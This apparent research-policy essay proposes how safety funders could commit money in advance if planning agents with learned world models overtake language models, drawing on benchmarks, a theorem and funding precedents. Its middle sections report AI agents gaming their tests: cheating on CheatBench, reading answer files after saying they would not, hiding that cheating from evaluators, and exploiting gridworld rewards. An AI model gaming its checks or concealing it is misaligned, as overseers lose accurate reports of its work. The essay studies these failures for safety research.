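Robots in daily use run into conditions that nobody tested. According to Liberal.gr, US agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials worry about stuck cars that police or firefighters have to deal with. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that good predictions are not enough in such cases, because developers validate a car under certain assumptions about visibility and sensors. The car must also detect when those assumptions fail and determine what that means for safety.

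Incident records for planning agents would be especially useful if they included the predictions behind each action. Investigators could then check whether the world model had predicted the wrong result or the cost function had given a harmful result a good score. Researchers have few real cases of either failure to study.

Putting robots to work also makes it easier to measure how reliable they are. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 laboratory attempts could still have a true failure rate of 14 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Ten robots that each do one task a minute could complete that many in just over six eight-hour days.

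Deployment can also speed up research by attracting investment and producing data. V-JEPA 2's world model learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, while 1,000 working robots could record 8,000 hours of it in eight hours. Much of that footage would be repetitive, but it would pair actions with their consequences, which ordinary internet video doesn't do. Bieller said companies had bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025 to generate data for AI models. A fleet could therefore help bring about a shift toward planning agents even if it contained none.

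### Hours of unassisted paid work by planners

A better indicator would count the hours of paid work that robots do without human help while choosing their actions with a learned world model. As an illustration, for each job *j*:

$$U=\sum_j h_j\,p_j\,(1-a_j)\,s_j$$

Here *h*ⱼ is the length of the job in hours. *p*ⱼ is 1 if a customer paid for the work, *a*ⱼ is 1 if a person helped at any point, and *s*ⱼ is 1 if the robot compared the predicted results of at least two courses of action; each is otherwise 0. Excluding the whole job if a person helped at all gives companies less room to argue about what counts as a brief intervention.

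Suppose 1,000 robots each run for 10 hours a day. If 40 percent of those 10,000 hours are paid work, 90 percent of the paid hours need no help, and 5 percent of those unassisted hours come from planners, *U* is 180 hours a day.

Driverless cars would need a separate count. Their software has long predicted how other road users will move and compared possible paths, so some fleets may already qualify. If each ride took 15 minutes, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides in February would total 100,000 hours a week, enough to hide any change among other robots. A car that plans only its route through traffic is also weak evidence about general-purpose systems. A trigger should therefore count only the hours of robots that use one model for several unrelated jobs.

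Nobody outside the companies could calculate *U* today. Operators have the invoices and remote-session records, while developers know whether the software searches over predicted outcomes. California's ride data cover some of the paid work cars do but don't include the control method. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance. An investigation could eventually produce figures on human help for cars. IFR could ask suppliers about control methods, though a supplier may not know how customers use a robot after the sale.

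A funder could begin by asking each of the few companies that sell world-action models for a quarterly range instead of an exact figure. An auditor could check a sample of jobs against the billing and remote-session records, then switch off the search on a few robots to see whether they do worse. For general-purpose robots, the first answers would probably be close to zero, since humanoids still do little paid work.

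## Planning inside language-model agents

A language model could begin to plan without anyone building a new kind of system, by comparing possible actions in its written reasoning or in internal calculations that nobody can read. Many of the signals discussed so far would then fail because they depend on an identifiable component. Testers can't switch off a search that has no separate module, and auditors can't count its chip-hours. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't rule out such planning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes a section on language models as implicit world models.

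### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, whatever its design, that can achieve enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

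The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works half the time, the error with a perfect agent (δ = 0) is at most 10 percentage points at depth 51 and 5 points at depth 201. For an agent with half the best possible success rate, the 10-point limit requires a depth of 101.

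The recovery method uses either-or goals. In an invented example, a robot pushes a door that opens 70 percent of the time. A researcher gives it two ways to succeed: press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a green button and have it open more than *k* times. A good agent presses green when *k* is 6 or less and red when *k* is 7 or more, because those choices are more likely to succeed. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives the researcher an estimate of 70 percent without inspecting the robot's internals.

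Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

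### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues note that they proved that the agent's behavior contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without predicting or comparing anything. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent has a fixed objective. The researcher supplies every goal, so the agent's choices don't show what it would pursue if nobody supplied one. An agent whose goals all concern the very next step needs no world model.

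The forum post *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* discusses the separate question of whether a system that reliably steers the world must contain both a model and a search. One example in the post is a black hole, which pulls distant matter into a small region without containing a model or a search.

If every sufficiently general agent has a world model, as the theorem implies, then finding one inside a language model gives funders only weak evidence of a shift toward planning agents. The finding would be about as likely without the shift as with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

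The theorem might be more useful to safety researchers. Richens and colleagues suggest that they could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check plans. But the error limit is loose for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 100 uses, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 51 could be off by two percentage points, so the extracted model might leave out the accident. Nobody has shown that current language models meet the theorem's assumptions, and the environments they work in are partly hidden and keep changing.

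### Text world models that predict a computer's response

Developers can also give a language-model agent a separate world model. For software work, this is a second language model that predicts how a computer will respond to a command. The agent can then check the predicted result of a command before running it.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on scripts designed to make them fail. The researchers used a free language model to write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. Two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, had to predict each script's exact output and its exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The researchers then ran the scripts in an isolated environment with a 30-second limit and compared the results with the predictions.

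| Difficulty | Correct output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Correct output, Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model hidden in the script | 96% | 55% |
| Code that looks familiar but behaves differently | 91% | 31% |
| Heavy computation | 48% | 31% |
| Details of software versions | 41% | 9% |
| Random or timing-dependent results | 31% | 9% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| Dependence on networks, clocks or devices | 5% | 11% |
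| All scripts | 48% | 23% |

The paper's headline failure rate of up to 95 percent comes from the 5 percent success rate in the row on networks, clocks and devices. Nobody could predict many of those outputs from the script alone, and one wrong character counted as a failure. The figure describes the worst case for an agent under attack, not ordinary use.

The models' exit-code predictions are more worrying. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 91 percent of the codes correctly and Code World Model 77 percent, but 612 of the 700 scripts finished normally, so a model that always predicted success would have scored 87 percent. Among the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld got 49 percent of the exit codes right and Code World Model 1 percent. In a longer test, both models underestimated the running time of 95 percent of the scripts. These errors make bad actions look good, which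 harms a planner more than making good actions look bad.

Better training could correct some of these failures, but no method can predict how long every program will run. Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model more information about the machine, predicting uncertain results several times, and limiting what the real system can do. They knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model.

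### Three places where foresight can fail

A correct prediction helps only if the agent considers it when deciding and changes its decision for the right reason. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how predictions enter the agent's decision, how reliable they are, and whether the agent uses their content.

The study compared agents with no added predictions, agents that could consult a world model, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on the world model's predictions. Four language models each served as both agent and world model. The agents worked on office-style digital tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and simulated household tasks. The table compares the agents with no added predictions to those with the compulsory check.

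| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Confirmed safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check raised the safety score of all four models on digital tasks. On household tasks, confirmed safe successes rose for one model and fell for three, so the paper's pessimistic title fits those results better. The check also used 6.3 times as many tokens on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household ones.

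Optional advice did little. Depending on the model, agents asked for it in 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and 0 to 16 percent of household tasks. On digital tasks, they usually changed their next action after receiving advice, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0 to 20 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested the reliability of seven prediction models by giving them records of earlier tasks and asking which later actions would break a safety rule. Several models missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite these misses because most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model catches two of them with no false alarms, its accuracy is 92 percent even though it missed eight of the ten risky actions.

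The researchers also tampered with the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks. When they reversed the risk judgments, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but the completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The agent may have looked safe mainly because it got so little done. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text also raised the safety score by 3.5 points. The check could still use the underlying risk judgment, which the researchers left in place, so this second increase is less surprising than it seems.

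Another test ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, so the agent received the real result instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with predictions. Knowing the result of one action didn't prevent violations later in the task. A planner that looks only one step ahead could have the same weakness, however good its world model is.

### Cheating on the measure of success

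Like planning agents, language-model agents can exploit the measure of success instead of doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on difficult tasks in ten categories, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but a file with the answer was within reach. Trying to read or use the file counted as cheating, but just noticing it didn't. The overall cheating score, which weights the ten categories equally, ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 47 percent.

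In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next step. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder often reduced cheating but didn't end it. Results also depended on wording. In a chess task, changing one sentence sharply reduced the cheating rate. A low cheating rate is limited reassurance because it shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities the researchers had planted.

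Cheating has also begun to interfere with measuring capabilities. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it, so the unflattering result is unlikely to be an exaggeration. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate is more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

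Long tasks give agents more time to find shortcuts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long programming tasks and found at least one attempted exploit in 15 of them. The attempts used only 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent optimizing for a high score with few tokens would have had a reason to try them. None of the attempts earned any reward, which suggests that careful test design can still contain the problem.

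Reward gaming has already had consequences beyond tests. Phan and colleagues report that it contributed to the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Old test worlds, new agents

AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of small grid-based games that researchers introduced in 2017 to study safety problems in reinforcement learning. Some of the games have two scores, a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted them to text and gave them to four language models.

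In one game, a shortcut crosses an area that the agent should avoid. GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 28.1 but a hidden score of only 13.4. In another, a boat should complete laps, but GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same small reward. This well-known kind of exploit earned it only 9.4 in visible reward, while a rival model that completed laps earned 24.1, so GPT-5-mini's mistake was at least partly shortsightedness.

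Good scores can also mislead. One model did very well on a game about accepting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The gap between visible and hidden scores widened because the models settled on a strategy that worked well enough before trying the safe one. Larger models, different prompts and changes to encourage exploration didn't solve the problem. But the prompts withheld the purpose of each game. When the researchers told one untrained model to complete laps in the boat game, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Misunderstanding therefore caused part of the failure, and clearer instructions can reduce it.

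### Who should study these failures

Work on how a search exploits a faulty measure would help with both today's agents and future planners, which suggests that research on planning agents should grow now, whichever design wins. If work on either kind of agent were worth half a unit even when the other kind took the lead, the 20 percent threshold given earlier for moving effort would fall to 12.5 percent.

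One could instead conclude that existing language-model teams should handle these failures, because they have the models, the training records and the people who design the rewards. Their methods may already work. Claude Opus 5.5's overall CheatBench score was about a quarter of that of Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, though Phan and colleagues didn't establish why. A new team of planning specialists could spend a year on the mathematics of cost functions when the problem could have been fixed by protecting the answer file better.

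The choice depends partly on whether the model cheats out of habit or by searching for ways to raise its score. Reinforcement learning can reward a trick until the model repeats it without comparing alternatives, in which case training against the trick may be enough. But a system that searches for the easiest way to raise its score would look for another exploit each time developers closed one.

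The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less, even when they came across an opportunity. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern across model sizes. On 30 programming tasks, it measured how much worse a program did on hidden tests than on the tests the model could see, and smaller models had larger gaps. However, a weak model could fail the hidden tests because it wrote bad code, without having tried to exploit anything.

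### A behavioral indicator

A test based on repair could separate the two explanations, and it would work even if the system had no identifiable planner. The following version is an illustration, not a published standard. Let *e* be the share of tasks on which an agent exploits the measure of success, using only opportunities that its developers have never seen. Testers measure *e* before and after the developers apply their usual fixes, such as clearer instructions, training against known exploits and stricter grading. They then give the repaired agent ten times its normal computing budget *b* and test it again:

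$$\rho=\frac{e_{\text{after}}(b)}{e_{\text{before}}(b)},\qquad g=e_{\text{after}}(10b)-e_{\text{after}}(b)$$

Suppose an agent exploits 40 percent of the tasks before the fixes. If the rate falls to 6 percent, ρ is 0.15, and the language-model team has a method that works on new cases. If the rate falls only to 32 percent, ρ is 0.8. If the larger budget then raises the rate to 48 percent, *g* is 16 points, as expected from a search that can compare more plans. A funder could count the indicator as met when ρ is above 0.5 and *g* is above 10 points for agents from two developers. Detecting a 16-point difference reliably would take about 150 tasks at each budget.

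A larger budget also gives an agent more time to find opportunities, so testers should calculate *g* only from runs in which the agent found one. They should also score the runs from system logs, because The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating. A high ρ by itself could just mean that the fixes were careless.

Repeated runs would help distinguish planning from confusion. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, which is randomness in its behavior. Planning theory mainly predicts bias, so an agent that exploits the same faulty measure in nine runs out of ten fits the theory better than one that fails in a different way each time. In the study, models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. This is evidence against the idea that today's agents already behave like planners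 with fixed objectives, though random errors can also be dangerous.

None of these evaluations measured both ρ and *g*, but they provide most of what is needed to do so. The CheatBench environments are public, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models to study the effect of reinforcement learning. The same kind of comparison could show whether that training raises *g*. Outsiders can change the instructions and grading for any model they can use, but only developers can retrain a closed model. An independent group could start with Kimi K3, which has public weights and scored 70 percent on CheatBench.

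## How research funders could commit in advance

If funders wait until a signal appears to decide how to respond, most of the people judging the evidence will be specialists in language models, and every current grantee will have something to lose. Setting the threshold and the response in advance lets a funder decide before anyone knows who will gain. No research funder appears to have published such a scheme for planning agents.

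### What funders offer now

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, and warned that "it's likely that our prioritization will change over time." It also said that each project "should either study LLMs or have insights that are plausibly transferable to LLMs."

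A study of how planners exploit badly written cost functions might have qualified, because language-model agents exploit faulty measures too. A study of how a robot's world model loses track of hidden obstacles would have been less likely to qualify. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and acknowledged that its list leaned toward subjects its grant evaluators knew. Evaluators judge familiar subjects better, but favoring those subjects puts research on a new kind of agent at a disadvantage until the funder hires someone who understands it.

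Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates. This protects the funder against being wrong about when transformative AI arrives, but not necessarily about how it is designed. *About Project Tailwind* describes the funder's newer call for people who want to found safety organizations. Its *Build something important* page also invites ideas that aren't on its list, so a founder could propose an organization to work on planning agents today.

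Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, comes closer to the subject. Its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), asks whether richer world models make AI systems more robust or mainly help them get around constraints, and which observable signals best predict misbehavior. But those signals would warn of failures in a particular system, not of a change in how developers build the most capable ones. The agenda sets priorities for one year, and Schmidt Sciences has since opened a call on the risks of many agents interacting.

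The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with public and private partners. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications and had £27 million in total funding. OpenAI, one of the donors, argued for research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This is very close to the argument for a standing program on planning agents, but OpenAI didn't state what evidence would lead it to give more.

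### Two funders that changed course

Schmidt Sciences responded to reasoning models with its own call, which offered up to $500,000 to teams that could start quickly and produce significant results within 12 to 18 months. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 20 of the resulting projects, including one on robots that reason in writing. Applications closed on 30 April 2025, seven and a half months after the o1 preview. Even if every team had started that day, the results would have come about 20 to 26 months after the preview, long after reasoning models became standard. A call on planning agents would probably take longer to produce results, because fewer people already know the subject.

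The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) moved money it had already set aside. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to check what AI agents propose to do. ARIA planned to fine-tune specialized AI systems for this work. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), program director David Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* reports that the agency therefore moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning. The program now focuses on a broader set of mathematical tools and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

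ARIA redirected £18 million of the program's £59 million, about 31 percent, because AI had changed. This shows that a public funder can redirect a large share of a program for that reason. ARIA made the decision by judgment, less than two years after publishing the original plan. Nobody outside the agency could have predicted when the change would come or checked whether it was late.

### The pandemic bonds and the slowest condition

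In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received high interest and agreed that some or all of their money would go to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. Together with related contracts, the bonds provided up to $425 million of cover.

For a coronavirus, a payout depended on the number of deaths, the spread between countries and the rate of growth, and could not be made until 12 weeks after the outbreak began. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The firm that calculated payouts confirmed on 17 April, 11 weeks later, that COVID-19 had met the conditions. By then it had killed more than 100,000 people. The World Bank divided about $196 million among 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

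The bonds paid nothing during an earlier Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and the disease barely spread beyond the first. A separate cash fund with looser rules did pay. The World Bank later dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

Each condition made a false alarm less likely, but an outbreak had to meet all of them, so the slowest one determined when the money was paid. A research trigger could avoid this delay by releasing some money after the first test and requiring a second test only for a larger amount. A research funder can also accept more false alarms than the World Bank could, because it has no investors who lose money each time.

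### A flood forecast in Bangladesh

In July 2020, forecasts showed severe flooding was likely along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The United Nations' emergency fund released $5.2 million, and before the flood peaked, the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households. The plan had two stages: a forecast roughly ten days ahead triggered preparations, and another about five days ahead triggered the payments.

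In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that received no payment. Those that received the cash were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets. The program did not choose recipients at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the effect.

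The agencies could act within days because they had already agreed on the forecast, the budget, the recipients and the method of payment. Research funders could use two stages as well. They could start cheap preparations, such as drafting a call for proposals, after a weak signal and release the grants after a stronger one. Drafting takes time because writing one section of a call usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a placement for trainee grantmakers.

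The comparison with floods has limits. Forecasters can test their river models every year, but AI methods change too rarely for such testing. Cash also helps a family the same day, whereas a research grant may take years to help anyone.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause development of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

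There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one company stops while the others continue, the risk may hardly fall, and the company that stopped loses influence over what happens next. But the pledge would have mattered most when pausing would hurt Anthropic most, which was also when Anthropic had the strongest reason to rewrite it. Any commitment that only its author enforces has the same weakness.

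A funder gives up much less by moving a tenth of its research budget than an AI company does by pausing, so it should be less tempted to back out. But funders still change their public plans easily. UK AISI announced that the Alignment Project's next round would open in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely that year. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, the organization announced that it was closing the fund behind the request and expected to support fewer projects than planned. Both funders may have had good reasons, but a funder could drop a trigger just as easily if it existed only as a paragraph on a website.

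### Who decides, and who holds the money

The judges should decide only whether the evidence meets a published test, not whether planning agents are the future of AI. A panel of five might include specialists in evaluation, statistics and control engineering, and exclude employees of AI developers and anyone who could apply for the money. Excluding potential applicants is hard in a small field, because the people who understand planners best often want grants to study them. The funder could pay the judges for their time and bar them from applying for two years. A 30-day deadline would prevent long delays in difficult cases.

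Funders can give up control of the decision in practice. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project goes through Renaissance Philanthropy, and UK AISI's existing process selects the projects. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection. A funder could likewise deposit a reserve with another foundation, with written instructions to release it when the panel finds that the evidence meets a test.

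A reserve matters more in AI safety than in most fields because much of the expected money depends on today's AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes the next wave of giving, estimated at $40 billion a year, as dependent on two stock-market listings. If planning agents suddenly overtook language models, shares in companies that sell language models could fall just when the trigger required more spending. A funder should therefore hold the reserve in assets whose value doesn't depend on those companies.

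Holding a large reserve delays grants, though. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organizations need time to hire and grow. A reasonable compromise would be a reserve that covers only the first year of extra spending. The funder could then start without canceling existing grants, and the regular budget could pay for later years.

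### Grants agreed in advance and people to use them

Faster funding decisions would save only a small part of the total response time. UK AISI (2025) aimed to make decisions 14 to 16 weeks after the Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, and Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. But cutting the decision from six months to 12 days would shorten the 48-month response in the earlier example by about 12 percent, because hiring, training and research take up the rest.

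Funders could also save time by agreeing grants in advance. A funder could review full proposals now, pay each team a small amount to prepare, and promise the balance if the trigger fires. By then, the team would already have chosen its problems, its test systems and the people it hoped to hire. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes funding in similar stages, with $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build an organization. A team that does well can apply for the next stage at any time. With a trigger, the second stage would depend on outside evidence as well as the team's progress.

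These proposals would go out of date, so the funder would have to review them every year or two. The reviews would take time from grantmakers, who are scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post, argues that the tiny number of advisers limits how much money donors can put to use, and Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main constraint. A small funder could probably keep only two or three proposals up to date.

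Researchers are the harder part to arrange. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) warns in a footnote that fundamental research often takes many years, or even decades, to produce usable techniques. No trigger gives that much notice, so the standing program has to train people beforehand, for instance by placing control engineers in safety groups on fellowships or paying language-model researchers to spend a few months a year on planners. When the trigger fires, these people can supervise newcomers.

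### Overrides, expiry dates and gaming

The pandemic bonds could not pay early even when a pandemic was obvious, while Anthropic could change its pledge whenever it chose. A funder could guard against both failures by making it easy to release money sooner than its rule requires and hard to release it later. Three of five judges might be enough to release money before any test is met, while four would have to agree to withhold it after a test is met, and for no more than six months. The judges would publish their reasons in both cases.

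Raised budgets should also end unless someone renews them. A plausible term is two years, after which the panel would check whether the test would still be met with current systems. But few researchers will leave a secure job for funding that may end in two years, and *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists Schmidt Sciences grants of one to three years. The funder could let existing grants finish after the raised budget ends and add six months' pay for people who have to find other work. The tests would also need to expire, perhaps after four years, because terms such as "training compute" can change meaning as methods change.

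Once a funder offers extra money for planning agents, many applicants may relabel their language model projects by adding a paragraph about planning. Eligibility should therefore depend on whether the system a project studies compares predicted outcomes before acting.

Researchers could also run comparisons until one comes out in their favor. If planners are no better than their rivals and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false win, 20 comparisons have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Requiring each win to be repeated independently would reduce that chance to about 5 percent. The panel should also accept only comparisons that testers registered before running them, so that it can see how many failed.

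### A worked example with a $10 million budget

This example is an illustration, for a funder that spends $10 million a year on AI safety. The raised shares would depend on three tests:

- A planner wins a matched comparison, and an independent group repeats the result.
- A leading developer sells a general-purpose product that chooses actions by searching over the predictions of a learned world model.
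- One leading developer spends more than 20 percent of its training compute on such systems.

| Tests met | Share for planning agents | Yearly amount | Researchers, at $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $0.5 million | 2 |
| One | 15% | $1.5 million | 6 |
| Two or three | 35% | $3.5 million | 14 |

On the square-root curve used earlier, these shares suit a funder whose estimate of the chance of a shift rises from about 5 percent to 10 and then 16 percent. If the tests were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, the curve would give shares of about 32 and 81 percent. The slower schedule makes sense because one system could meet all three tests and the funder would struggle to find dozens of good specialists at once.

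The move to 35 percent would still be difficult. If grants last two years on average, the funder has already promised about half of each year's $10 million. Adding $3 million would use 60 percent of the rest, so the funder might need two years to complete the move. A reserve of $1 million would cover the first step, from 5 to 15 percent, for one year.

The percentages also don't suit every budget. Two researchers are fewer than the half-dozen a group may need, so three funders of this size might pool their standing programs. For Coefficient Giving, five percent of $1 billion would pay for 200 researchers, a third of the roughly 600 technical posts counted in 2025, but far fewer than 200 people are ready to study planning agents.

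Funders can arrange only the first test themselves, and the standing program should pay for it. The other two depend on what developers disclose. If a company will not say whether its product searches over predicted outcomes, the panel could commission an outside investigation, but it shouldn't treat the refusal as proof. Relying on disclosure makes the rule slower to trigger, and the panel may record the compute test as met last even if it was met first.

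### Three recent events the rule would have ignored

The false alarm of July 2025 would have left the share at 5 percent, because HRM was not a planning agent and no leading developer sold it. A looser test, such as "a new design beats leading language models on a respected benchmark", would have moved $1 million a year based on the original paper.

AMI Labs would have been a harder case. The company was founded to build planners, so if it counted as a leading developer, it could meet the compute test by itself. The funder therefore needs to define "leading developer". It could define one as a company that ranks among the top five on a named index of general capability or among the ten largest users of training compute. AMI has no product and is very unlikely to qualify on either measure today, but it would and should qualify if its planners became good enough.

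The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would not have met a test either, because nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra contains a separate planner. If OpenAI disclosed that the model searches over a learned world model, that would meet the product test at once and might also meet the compute test. This one disclosure could raise the share from 5 to 35 percent in a month, so the funder might want to require evidence from a second company before taking the larger step.

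A rule that never triggered would also pass these three checks, so it is more informative to imagine that a funder had written the same tests for large language models in 2017. OpenAI opened commercial access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and training it probably took more than 20 percent of the company's training compute that year. Two tests might therefore have been met 29 months before ChatGPT, enough time for a funder with a standing program to respond. This reading is generous, because the funder would have had to pick language models out of several promising methods and might not have counted OpenAI as a leading developer. For reasoning models, only the o1 preview itself would have met the product test, six months before the method became standard.

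### Whether to add a behavioral test

The three tests would miss a language model that had learned to plan internally. The behavioral indicator described earlier, which measures whether exploitation continues after repairs and grows with computing power, could detect such a system.

Adding this indicator as a fourth test, with the same weight as the others, would make false alarms more common. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any year, independently of the others. With three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 14 percent, and the chance of two or more is 0.7 percent. A fourth test would raise these to 19 percent and 1.4 percent. The increase is tolerable, but the 5 percent figure is only a guess for this indicator, which nobody has yet measured in full.

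A better reason to keep the behavioral test separate is that it calls for different spending, since existing language-model teams may be best placed to respond. If the test is met, the funder could release $1 million a year for their work without counting the result toward the 35 percent level. The funder should first measure the indicator for a year without tying money to it, to see how often ordinary agents meet it and whether developers can lower the score by training on the test without fixing the problem.

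### A fixed share would be simpler

A funder could instead spend the same share of its safety research budget on planning agents every year. A fixed share is hard to game, lets researchers plan their careers, and doesn't need judges to decide whether a trigger has been met. For a fair comparison, the fixed share should cost as much as the trigger scheme would if no shift to planning agents came.

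If ten years pass without a shift, and one false alarm raises the trigger scheme's share to 15 percent for two of them, the scheme spends $7 million in total, the same as a fixed share of 7 percent. In another scenario, a shift comes at the end of year ten and research needs two years to become useful, so only money spent in the first eight years counts. In the case with a warning, one test is met at the start of year six and another at the start of year eight.

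| What happens | Trigger scheme | Fixed 7% share |
|---|---|---|
| No shift, one false alarm: total spending | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Shift with a warning: useful spending | $9.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Shift without a warning: useful spending | $4.0 million | $5.6 million |

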